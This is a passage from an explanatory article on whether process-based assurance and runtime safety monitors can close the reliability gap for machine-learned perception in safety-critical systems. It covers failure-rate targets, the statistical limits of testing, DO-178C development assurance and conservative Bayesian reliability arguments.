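# Can process-based assurance and runtime safety monitors close the reliability gap for learned components?

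## What is the reliability gap, and how is it supposed to be closed?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, self-driving cars and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. Because such failures must be very rare, engineers have to make these systems safe and also give regulators good grounds for believing that they are. Over several decades, engineers have developed methods for doing both with conventional hardware and software.

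Those methods are hard to apply to learned components. A learned component gets its behaviour from fitting a mathematical model, usually a neural network, to data, rather than from code that a programmer writes to a specification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aerospace, railway and car industries, points out that data determine what a learned component does, as instructions do for an ordinary program. Fitting the model adjusts millions or even billions of numbers, and nobody can inspect those numbers and explain why the component will correctly recognise the next image of a pedestrian.

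The reliability gap is the difference between the failure rate a use requires and the failure rate anyone can justify for the learned component. Even a very reliable pedestrian detector would leave the gap open if its makers couldn't prove how reliable it was. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) likewise distinguishes building a dependable system from justifying confidence in it.

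### Errors, failures and hazards

In standard dependability terms, a failure occurs when a system departs from the behaviour that its specification states or its users expect. A fault, such as a design mistake or a broken part, causes an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system. An uncorrected error can become a failure. For safety purposes, a failure rate counts only dangerous failures per hour of operation. Delseny and colleagues warn that machine-learning researchers use "error" differently, to mean roughly the distance between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned. A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm unless something intervenes.

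These distinctions matter when a car's camera system misses a pedestrian. If she is walking away along a distant pavement, the component has erred, but the car would have driven the same way had it detected her, and nobody is harmed. If she steps off the kerb ten metres ahead, the same error can kill her. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, therefore distinguish hazardous misperceptions from the rest. They look for weather, light and road conditions in which an acceptably small proportion of misperceptions lead to hazards.

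A system can also fail even when its sensors detect something. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the system then kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so the tracking software never established a path for her. Counting only detections would treat several of those seconds as a partial success.

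It may seem odd to speak of a probability of failure for a fixed piece of software. A trained network that no longer learns returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so an image that defeats it once will defeat it every time. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, answers that the uncertainty lies in the surroundings: nobody knows when the next input that triggers a failure will turn up. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, turns this thought into a formula. Let P(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use, and let W(x) equal 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then, summing over all possible inputs,

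probability of a wrong output = Σ W(x) · P(x).

The network determines W and the conditions of use determine P, so the same network has one error probability in a quiet suburb and another in a city centre. A reliability figure therefore means little without an operational profile, which describes how often different situations occur in real use. The formula also counts every wrong output, harmful or not, so it gives an error rate rather than a rate of dangerous failures.

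### How rare is rare enough?

Safety engineers set a target failure rate per hour for systems that work continuously, and a target probability of failure on demand for systems that act only in an emergency. Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a given occasion when it is needed. Littlewood gives the examples of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control and 10⁻³ per demand for the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

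The aircraft figure follows from a rule about whole fleets. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. At about 90 minutes a flight, the larger number is 1.5 billion hours, so fewer than one catastrophe in that time means a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures, and Pai cites an allowance of 10⁻³ per flight hour for those with minor effects, such as a slight rise in the crew's workload.

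For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby start from American roads, where about 40,000 people die each year and the fatal accident rate is a little over ten per billion miles. Because self-driving cars should do better than human drivers, Bloomfield and Rushby take one death per billion miles as a first target. A car that averages 30 mph needs about 33 million hours to cover a billion miles, which gives 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. They round this up generously to 10⁻⁷. The original 2022 text of the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles also suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. That figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and the rules let manufacturers argue for other measures.

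The public may want far more than that. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold cut in Germany's roughly 3,200 road deaths a year would be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. They therefore find it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human driving. Ten deaths per billion miles at 30 mph is 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so the stricter target would be between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is in the range expected of aircraft.

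Many industries set reliability targets as bands instead of single figures. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous or frequent use | Probability of failure on demand, for rare use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
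| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Aviation has its own standards, but its target for catastrophic failures would be at the strictest end of level 4 on this scale. The rounded car target of 10⁻⁷ falls on the border between levels 2 and 3.

### What error rates does learned perception have?

Published results for object detectors appear to fall far short of these numbers. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran YOLOv8, an object detector from 2023, on 2,693 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday pictures. The detector found 64.3 per cent of the 10,777 labelled persons in those photographs, and 66.1 per cent of those in a separate set of pictures with rain, snow or fog. A person counted as found only if the detector was at least 50 per cent certain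 and its box overlapped the labelled one sufficiently. A lower certainty threshold would have found more people but produced more false detections. COCO also differs from a driving test. It includes small and half-hidden figures, and a real vehicle has many chances to detect the same person, often with several sensors.

An engineer cannot work out how often a car with this detector would hit pedestrians from the miss rate of 36 per cent per person alone. The engineer would also have to know how many of the missed people were in the vehicle's path, how often such encounters occur, how many images the system gets of each encounter, and whether misses on successive images tend to coincide. The last factor can outweigh all the others.

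Pai considers a system that warns the crew if a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a failure counts as minor, and the safety analysis allows the learned component at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed confirmations per taxi operation. The component examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. Pai then requires the network to miss the sign in no more than one image in ten.

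A miss rate of 0.1 looks hopeless beside a target of 0.0002. Yet if misses on different images are independent, the chance of 7 or more misses among 12 images is

Σ C(12, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12, ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is comfortably inside the budget. (C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.) The trouble is the word "independent". Consecutive frames from one camera show nearly the same scene, and Pai acknowledges that they are correlated. In the extreme case, where the network gets all twelve images right or all twelve wrong, the chance of missing the sign is simply 0.1, or 500 times the budget. Pai uses independence only to set the requirement and insists that verification must use data without it. A per-image error rate of one in ten is thus compatible with a component that easily meets its target and with one that fails it by a factor of 500.

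### An illustrative shuttle

Suppose a driverless shuttle bus has one pedestrian conflict an hour, meaning an encounter in which it will hit someone unless it detects the person and brakes. Even with all the images from a conflict, its learned detector misses the person 1 time in 10,000, and nothing else on board catches the miss. The target is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

The shuttle then fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The target is 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the gap is a factor of 10,000. A fleet of 100 such shuttles, each running 12 hours a day, would hit somebody about every eight days. At the target rate, it would hit somebody about once in 230 years.

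The miss rate is an assumption, but not an unusual one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a study of automated vehicles, also assumes a perception failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for each hazardous state. The example also assumes that someone has justified the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is already demanding. If the detector actually missed only one person in a hundred million, but the evidence supported a miss rate no lower than 1 in 10,000, the shuttle would be safe and the gap would still be a factor of 10,000.

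Sometimes the operator can narrow the reliability gap by changing the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle a dedicated, isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception. If the vehicle has to share the road, the missing reliability must come from another source.

### Two remedies

Process-based assurance justifies trust in a component by how its makers specified, built, reviewed and tested it. Civil aviation treats ordinary software this way. Pai explains that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and reserve numerical targets for hardware. Software instead gets a development assurance level, which requires more rigour the worse the effects of a failure would be. Engineers identify the hazards, write requirements that remove or mitigate them, and check the specification and the code against those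 requirements. They can then present their reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system meets a stated safety claim. They infer that careful work leaves few faults and that few faults make failures rare, because testing alone would take impossibly long to show such low failure rates. For learned components, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a proposal from several research groups to keep the hazard analysis and the requirements, then assemble training data of sufficient size, coverage and quality to encompass them all.

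The other remedy is a runtime monitor, which checks a component's inputs, internal state or outputs while it operates. A monitor that can override the component is called a guard. On the shuttle, a guard might be a plain radar that triggers the brakes when anything solid comes too close, whatever the learned detector reports. Nobody then has to show that the detector is right in all circumstances, because the guard handles the circumstances that actually arise. A guard's value depends on its coverage, which is the share of the detector's dangerous failures that it detects and averts, and on its false alarms, which are interventions when the shuttle would have been safe anyway. The guard would need 99.99 per cent coverage to close the shuttle's gap on its own. Zimmermann and colleagues, who built a monitor, argue that accuracy on a test set is not enough at safety integrity level 4, and that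 the system also needs mechanisms to detect and control unsafe behaviour while it runs.

### The trustworthiness and dependability perspectives

The choice of remedy reflects a disagreement about where to look for assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby call the two sides the "trustworthiness" and "dependability" perspectives. The trustworthiness perspective seeks assurance in the learned component itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination. The dependability perspective places as little trust in the component as possible and surrounds it with less complex systems, some of them conventionally engineered, that can intervene. The labels are Bloomfield and Rushby's own, and they are slightly awkward because dependability engineers ordinarily treat the two words as synonyms.

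Bloomfield and Rushby, who write from a dependability perspective, hold that strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, and that this understanding is not currently possible for learned components. They also complain that work from the trustworthiness perspective often fails to realistically assess potential harms and the confidence needed in eliminating them. Their preferred approach has a precedent in how engineers learned to use commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

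Neither remedy belongs to just one perspective. A disciplined process serves trustworthiness when engineers apply it to the neural network, but it serves dependability when they apply it to the shuttle's radar guard, because somebody has to justify trust in the guard too. Monitors divide in a similar way, since some are themselves neural networks and again raise the question of whether a learned component can be trusted, which they were meant to settle.

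A pure dependability perspective is hard to maintain when safety depends on perception. An ordinary navigation system can check whether an unmanned aircraft has left its permitted airspace. But to check whether the road ahead is clear of pedestrians, a guard has to perceive them, which is difficult to do well without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both perspectives. They place designs on a spectrum between the two, according to how much of the safety argument rests on the learned component.

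## Why can testing alone not show a very low failure rate?

The most direct way to justify a failure rate is to run the system and count its failures. If the system is safe, the count will usually be zero, so the justification depends on how much a run without failures proves.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that the system runs for n hours without failing is

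P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn).

If the failure rate λ is 3/n per hour, the probability of n failure-free hours is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, and it is smaller for any higher rate. Engineers who observe n failure-free hours can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The confidence describes the test, which a system with a higher rate would fail at least 95 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because e⁻⁴·⁶ is about 1 per cent. For systems that act only on demand, n counts demands instead of hours. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies this bound to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. At 95 per cent confidence, a continuously running function needs 300,000 failure-free hours for level 1 and 300 million for level 4.

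The shuttle's target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour also requires 300 million failure-free hours, or 460 million for 99 per cent confidence. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 12 hours a day, accumulates 438,000 hours a year and would need about 685 years to reach even the smaller number, so testing cannot confirm the target. The same fleet could show in 25 days that the rate is below the 10⁻⁴ per hour assumed in the example, because that takes only 30,000 failure-free hours.

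A system that meets the target can also easily fail this test. A shuttle with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour has only a 5 per cent chance of completing the 300 million hours without a failure. To have a three-in-four chance, it would need a true rate of about 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the rate its makers want to demonstrate.

### Test time for flight software

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center published the standard calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They start from a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so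 expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

A test that stops at the first failure would also be very poor at telling good systems from bad ones. If the testers accept a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good system, they would pass a system with ten times the acceptable failure rate more than half the time. To cut the risk of passing such a system to about 1 per cent, they would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. That is 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of running in total, the same amount that the zero-failure bound requires for a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

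The requirement looks even more extreme when expressed per input. Flight control software typically processes ten or more inputs a second. At ten a second, a 10-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the permitted probability of failure per input is 10⁻⁹ divided by 360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Extrapolating from repaired bugs

Testers normally fix the cause of each failure and keep testing, so the program should improve. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that improvement and uses the curve to predict the failure rate of the latest version. If the prediction were trustworthy, testers would not have to test the final version for thousands of years.

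Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier NASA experiment with six programs. In one program, A1, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that each repair cuts the failure probability by about three-quarters. If that trend continues, the testers must remove 23 bugs before the predicted rate falls below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

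A tester can repair a bug only after it causes a failure. The model predicts that bug 23 causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These estimates are generous because they assume the line stays straight far beyond the data. The target for A1 is nearly 300 billion times lower than the last failure probability anyone measured. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) warns that nobody can trust growth models in advance, and that even a model that generally works for a system sometimes makes badly wrong predictions. It also cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.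 A team could fix many such bugs and hardly change the failure rate.

Learned components make the extrapolation harder to defend. A simple reliability growth argument assumes that each repair removes one fault and adds none. The usual repair for a neural network is more training, which can change its response to inputs it previously handled correctly.

### What can testing validate?

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, much as Butler and Finelli did, that testing can validate modest levels of reliability but not the extreme levels that some critical systems require. Strigini (2025) recalled in a workshop talk that Littlewood had begun asking in the 1980s how the makers of Airbus's computerised flight controls had turned a requirement of 10⁻⁹ into a claimed fact. Strigini argued that writing out the probabilistic argument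 can show that a claim is outlandish, and that a more modest version may be provable with some additional evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini also offer a simple rule for judging a failure-free record. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. One way to get this result is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand and update on the record. The probability of surviving a further t hours is then

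n / (n + t),

which is one half when t equals n. Anyone who wants a 95 per cent chance of survival can look ahead only one-nineteenth as far as the record reaches back, so 19 good years would support a forecast for one more. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the even-odds rule to the aircraft target. A test of 10⁹ hours takes around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies.

If engineers already have other information that gives them good reason to trust a system, they can combine it with the test results, for instance by conservative Bayesian inference, and need fewer hours of testing. That information must come from a source other than the test itself.

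### Rarely used functions

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system seldom calls on a function, and testers can run the function quickly, they can fit many years of use into a short test. The expected test time is

R · K · t / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour of real use, t is the length of the mission in hours, and P is the permitted probability of failure. With a 10-hour mission, a permitted probability of 10⁻⁹ and a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli get these results:

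| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic. Testers cannot choose how often a system receives inputs, and programs that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one. Checking that each answer is right also takes time.

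Testing alone can show a very low failure rate for some software that runs only on demand. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports on an automated test environment at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core. A claim of one failure in a million demands, at 99 per cent confidence, requires 4.61 million successful tests, which a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes. Within a day, the same machine could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. Ashmore accepts that for continuously running software, a claim of one failure in a million hours would require 4.61 million hours of failure-free operation, which he thinks stretches plausibility.

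The protection system at Sizewell B, which has a target failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, is one of the easier cases. Showing that it meets this target with 99 per cent confidence takes 4,600 failure-free demands. A network that processes camera images cannot be tested exhaustively, since even a greyscale image of ten by ten pixels has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values. Testers have to sample the inputs and know that they are sampling the right ones.

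### What a valid test assumes

The zero-failure bound is easy to derive but harder to apply to a real system. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that statistical evaluation of software rests on unwarranted assumptions and gives over-optimistic failure rates. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples break the conditions for treating software runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. His reply defends the mathematics, but engineers must still show that the conditions hold.

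The test must follow an accurate operational profile. Ladkin's 2015 paper describes software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records don't contain that combination, so they show an excellent history. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see the software fail, even though the customer's use differs from the recorded use in only that one way. A vehicle's operational profile is also hard to determine because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it changes with new roads and roadworks.

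A person or program must also judge every test result correctly. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n, which would be tolerable. A blind spot shared by the judge and the system is much worse. If both fail to notice people in dark clothing at night, for example, the test will never record those failures, however long it runs.

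Test outcomes are especially hard to judge when a monitor intervenes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users. Salako and Muhammad also find that even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic if the log records failures without separating missed hazards from false alarms.

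The system must stay the same during the test and afterwards. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the time between significant software updates, which include further training and changes to the decision threshold. If the operator of the 100 shuttles retrained the detector every 30 days, each version would accumulate 36,000 hours. If no failures occurred, those hours would support a failure rate below about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the count would restart with the next version. A system can also change without an update if it carries data over from one run to the next. Protection systems that return to a fixed starting state after each demand avoid this problem, so Ladkin considers them good candidates for statistical testing.

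Finally, the system's environment must be stable, including the parts that nobody thought relevant. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured the assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A long record from places without jammers would not have revealed this dependence.

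Stable conditions can also mislead because a long spell of easy ones produces a long run of successes. Salako and Muhammad calculate the least confidence that a failure-free record can justify when the assessor has some doubt that the trials are independent. As the record grows, this confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long run without failures looks more like evidence that conditions stayed easy than that the classifier is reliable.

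### What simulation changes

Each shuttle has a pedestrian conflict only once an hour, so its detector seems to fit Butler and Finelli's exception. If a computer could simulate one conflict in ten seconds, 1,000 computers would get through 300 million in about five weeks without endangering anyone, and the 685 years would no longer be an obstacle.

Simulation also relaxes some of the assumptions. The simulator places every pedestrian, so the judge has an exact record of what the detector should have seen. Testers can replay a conflict with and without the monitor's intervention, so they don't have to guess whether braking was necessary. They can also rerun the whole test after an update.

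Simulation does not reduce the problem of the operational profile. It is commonly used for scenario-based testing, in which testers choose difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur. To calculate an overall probability of failure, Zhao and colleagues multiply the failure probability in each class of scenario by that class's share of real use, then add the results. Someone still has to measure those shares on real roads. Tests in a fixed simulated world also can't reveal when real conditions change.

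On top of this, simulation adds an assumption of its own, which is that the detector fails in the simulator as often as it would on the road. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into three parts:

difference = sampling error in simulation + simulator bias + sampling error on the road.

Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error in the simulated estimate. In an invented example, a vehicle has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The testers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but they get only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91 per cent. They reach 95 per cent only after they improve the simulator.

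A tolerance of two percentage points is far too wide for a target of one failure in a hundred million conflicts. When failures are that rare, a small road sample will almost always contain none, and a simulator that also produces none will appear to match it perfectly. Yet 500 failure-free road scenarios show only that the true failure probability is below 0.6 per cent. To confirm directly that the simulator is right about much rarer failures, testers would need the road hours that simulation was meant to save. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the statistics combined with evidence that the simulator's physical models are appropriate and that its developers built it well.

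## How does a careful development process justify trust in ordinary software?

Airliners enter service after flight tests far too short to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For the software on board, regulators rely mainly on evidence of how carefully its makers built it. The regulators' guidelines, DO-178C (2011), lightly revise DO-178B (1992). *What is DO-178B?*, a page by the programming-tool maker AdaCore, describes three elements: objectives for each part of the software's life cycle, activities that achieve them, and documents that serve as evidence.

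The development assurance levels run from A to E. Level A is for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, and level E is for software whose failure would not affect the aircraft's capabilities or the pilots' workload. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) counts 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D.

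### One requirement, from hazard to code

An autopilot's altitude-hold mode keeps an aeroplane at a set height. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use this mode to illustrate a system requirement. Their example of a hazard is an uncommanded pitch-down, in which the nose drops although nobody ordered it. The details that follow are invented.

Hazard analysis begins before the software work. Grazebrook (2025), an Airbus engineer, points out in the mailing-list thread *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* that a separate standard, ARP4754B, governs the system-level process that leads into DO-178C. The system engineers ask what would happen if each signal were late, wrong or absent. They find that an altimeter reading too high would make the autopilot dive, so they write a requirement that altitude hold shall disengage if both altimeters are reporting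 and their readings differ by more than 200 feet, or if the pilot presses the disconnect button.

Software engineers turn this into a design that specifies how often the program compares the readings and how it filters out noise. Programmers then write the code. Reviewers compare the design with the requirement and the code with the design, and for critical software many of the reviewers must be people other than the author. The team also keeps traceability records, which link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Anyone can also use these links to trace a line of code back to the requirement it implements.

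The testers derive their tests from the requirement, then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests exercised. Level A calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The altitude-hold rule has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

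| Both altimeters reporting | Readings differ by over 200 feet | Button pressed | Altitude hold disengages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If some code never runs during the tests, the team has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is unnecessary. Even full coverage needs interpretation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* separates what engineers measured, such as MC/DC tests that found no errors, from what they want to conclude, such as the absence of unreachable code. In an assurance case, engineers have to cite a theory that connects the two.

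The requirement is flawed, however. In the second test, one altimeter has stopped reporting, and the autopilot keeps following the other with no second reading to check against. The test still passes because the software does what the engineers asked for.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks, which they take from the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for future aircraft certification in the United States. Intent means that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. A noise filter that delayed the altimeter comparison by ten seconds could violate intent. Correctness means that the program does what the specification says. A programmer who compared feet with metres would violate correctness.

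Innocuity requires engineers to show that any part of the program that does not come from the requirements has no unacceptable impact. Such parts are common. For instance, a team that needs a few trigonometric functions usually installs a whole library. A check for innocuity should catch things like the hidden maintenance mode in Ladkin's example, because no customer requirement would lead to it.

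Engineers can in principle do all three tasks perfectly, because each involves comparing one engineering product with another. Before that, they have to validate the requirements by showing that a system that meets them will be safe in its real surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about those surroundings to be among the most difficult and fault-prone parts of the process.

### From absence of faults to absence of failures

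Rushby and colleagues argue that these activities are meant to build confidence, and that more objectives should make assessors more confident that the software is completely free of the kind of faults that matter. None of the activities measures a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues also point out that assessors don't expect to find many faults at the end, because many late discoveries would cast serious doubt on the development.

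Let t be the probability that the software has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. If it has one, let q be its probability of failure in each trial, where a trial might be a demand or a flight. Then

P(no failure in n trials) = t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If t is 0.95, the software has at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing dangerously, however many flights it makes. If the software were known to have a failure rate above zero, that chance would fall towards zero as the number of flights grew.

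The software may still be faulty. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine avionics with a 90 per cent chance of having no catastrophic faults and, if it does have any, a 1 per cent chance of failure on every flight. The 90 per cent figure alone would arguably meet the rule that no catastrophe is expected in the life of the fleet, but few people would board the aeroplane. Testing helps because it soon reveals faults that cause such frequent failures.

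### Combining belief with testing

To combine the two kinds of evidence, an assessor seems to need to know how often the software would fail if it were faulty, a quantity called q. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can judge this. People estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do, but experts in critical software get little such practice. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore assume the value of q that gives the worst prediction, and prove that no wider spread of possible values would give a worse one. This is a form of conservative Bayesian inference.

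Suppose the software has passed n independent trials, and let x = (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty program would have passed them too. The probability of surviving m more trials is then at least

min over 0 < x < 1 of [t + (1 − t)x^(1 + m/n)] / [t + (1 − t)x].

The denominator is the chance of passing the test, and the numerator is the chance of passing it and then surviving m further trials. The worst q is intermediate, because a program that failed often would probably have failed the test, and one that almost never failed would probably survive the further trials too.

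Take t = 0.95 and m = 10n, so that the software must last ten times as long as its test. The minimum occurs at x ≈ 0.78, which corresponds to a faulty program that fails about once in 4n trials:

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 0.953 / 0.989 ≈ 0.964.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 programs have no faults and 50 do. The test passes 989 of them: all 950 faultless programs and 39 of the faulty ones. About 36 of those 39 then fail over the longer period that follows, so about 953 of the 989 survive, or 96 per cent.

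If t is 0.05, the worst case moves to x ≈ 0.62, and only 50 of the 1,000 programs are free of faults. Another 589 have faults but pass the test by luck, and nearly all of these fail later. About 55 of the 639 that pass survive, or just under 9 per cent.

The same formula gives these lower bounds for other cases:

| Prior probability of no faults | Chance of surviving as long as the test again | Chance of surviving ten times as long |
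|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the 95 per cent case to claim that n failure-free hours make another 10n likely, where testing alone would give only even odds of another n. Most of that confidence comes from the prior belief, so a developer with a weak prior cannot claim the factor of ten. Even without any test, the chance of survival would be at least 95 per cent, and the test raises it by little more than one point. The test helps mainly in the near future, where it cuts the chance of failure from as much as 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

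The worst-case assumption also matters a great deal. Under it, an assessor who gave a program a 5 per cent chance of being fault-free, and then saw it pass 1,000 trials, could be only 9 per cent sure that it would pass another 10,000. An assessor who knew nothing about how a faulty program behaves might instead treat every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and would then be 98 per cent sure. This assumption implies that a faulty program fails half the time on average, so hardly any faulty program would have survived the first 1,000 trials.

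A single dangerous failure reduces the probability of no faults to zero, so the argument no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because engineers who find such a failure normally withdraw the product and repair it. The calculation also depends on independent trials. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The paper adapts conservative inference for assessors who doubt independence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the worst-case predictions but keeps the Bernoulli model.

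Even a factor of ten is not enough to cover a whole fleet's lifetime. Rushby and colleagues suppose about 1,000 test flights before certification, a tiny fraction of the flights the fleet will make. They would therefore make predictions only for the first months of service, then extend them as the fleet completes more flights.

### Where could a 95 per cent belief come from?

The 95 per cent is an assumption. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support such a figure. A company might show that its earlier, similar products turned out to have no faults, or that its checks catch a known share of the faults usually present. Both need data that few organisations have, and even a long record without failures does not fully prove that a product had no faults. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because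 of a flaw those objectives should exclude. This would quantify expert opinion without testing whether it is correct.

Published defect counts give a rough idea of how likely a program is to be free of defects. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code in a smart-card project by the British company Praxis, whose results were the best he knew of. If defects were scattered at random with that density, a program of 1,000 lines would have about a 96 per cent chance of containing none. For 100,000 lines, the size of the primary protection software at Sizewell B, the chance would be under 2 per cent.

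These figures are probably too pessimistic, because many defects are harmless and defects tend to cluster, which leaves more programs with none. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which typically 80 per cent of the components had no defects. Still, larger programs are clearly less likely to be free of defects. Littlewood thinks nobody would believe a claim that a complex primary system is perfect, and would reserve such claims for a much simpler backup.

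### Do process levels correspond to failure rates?

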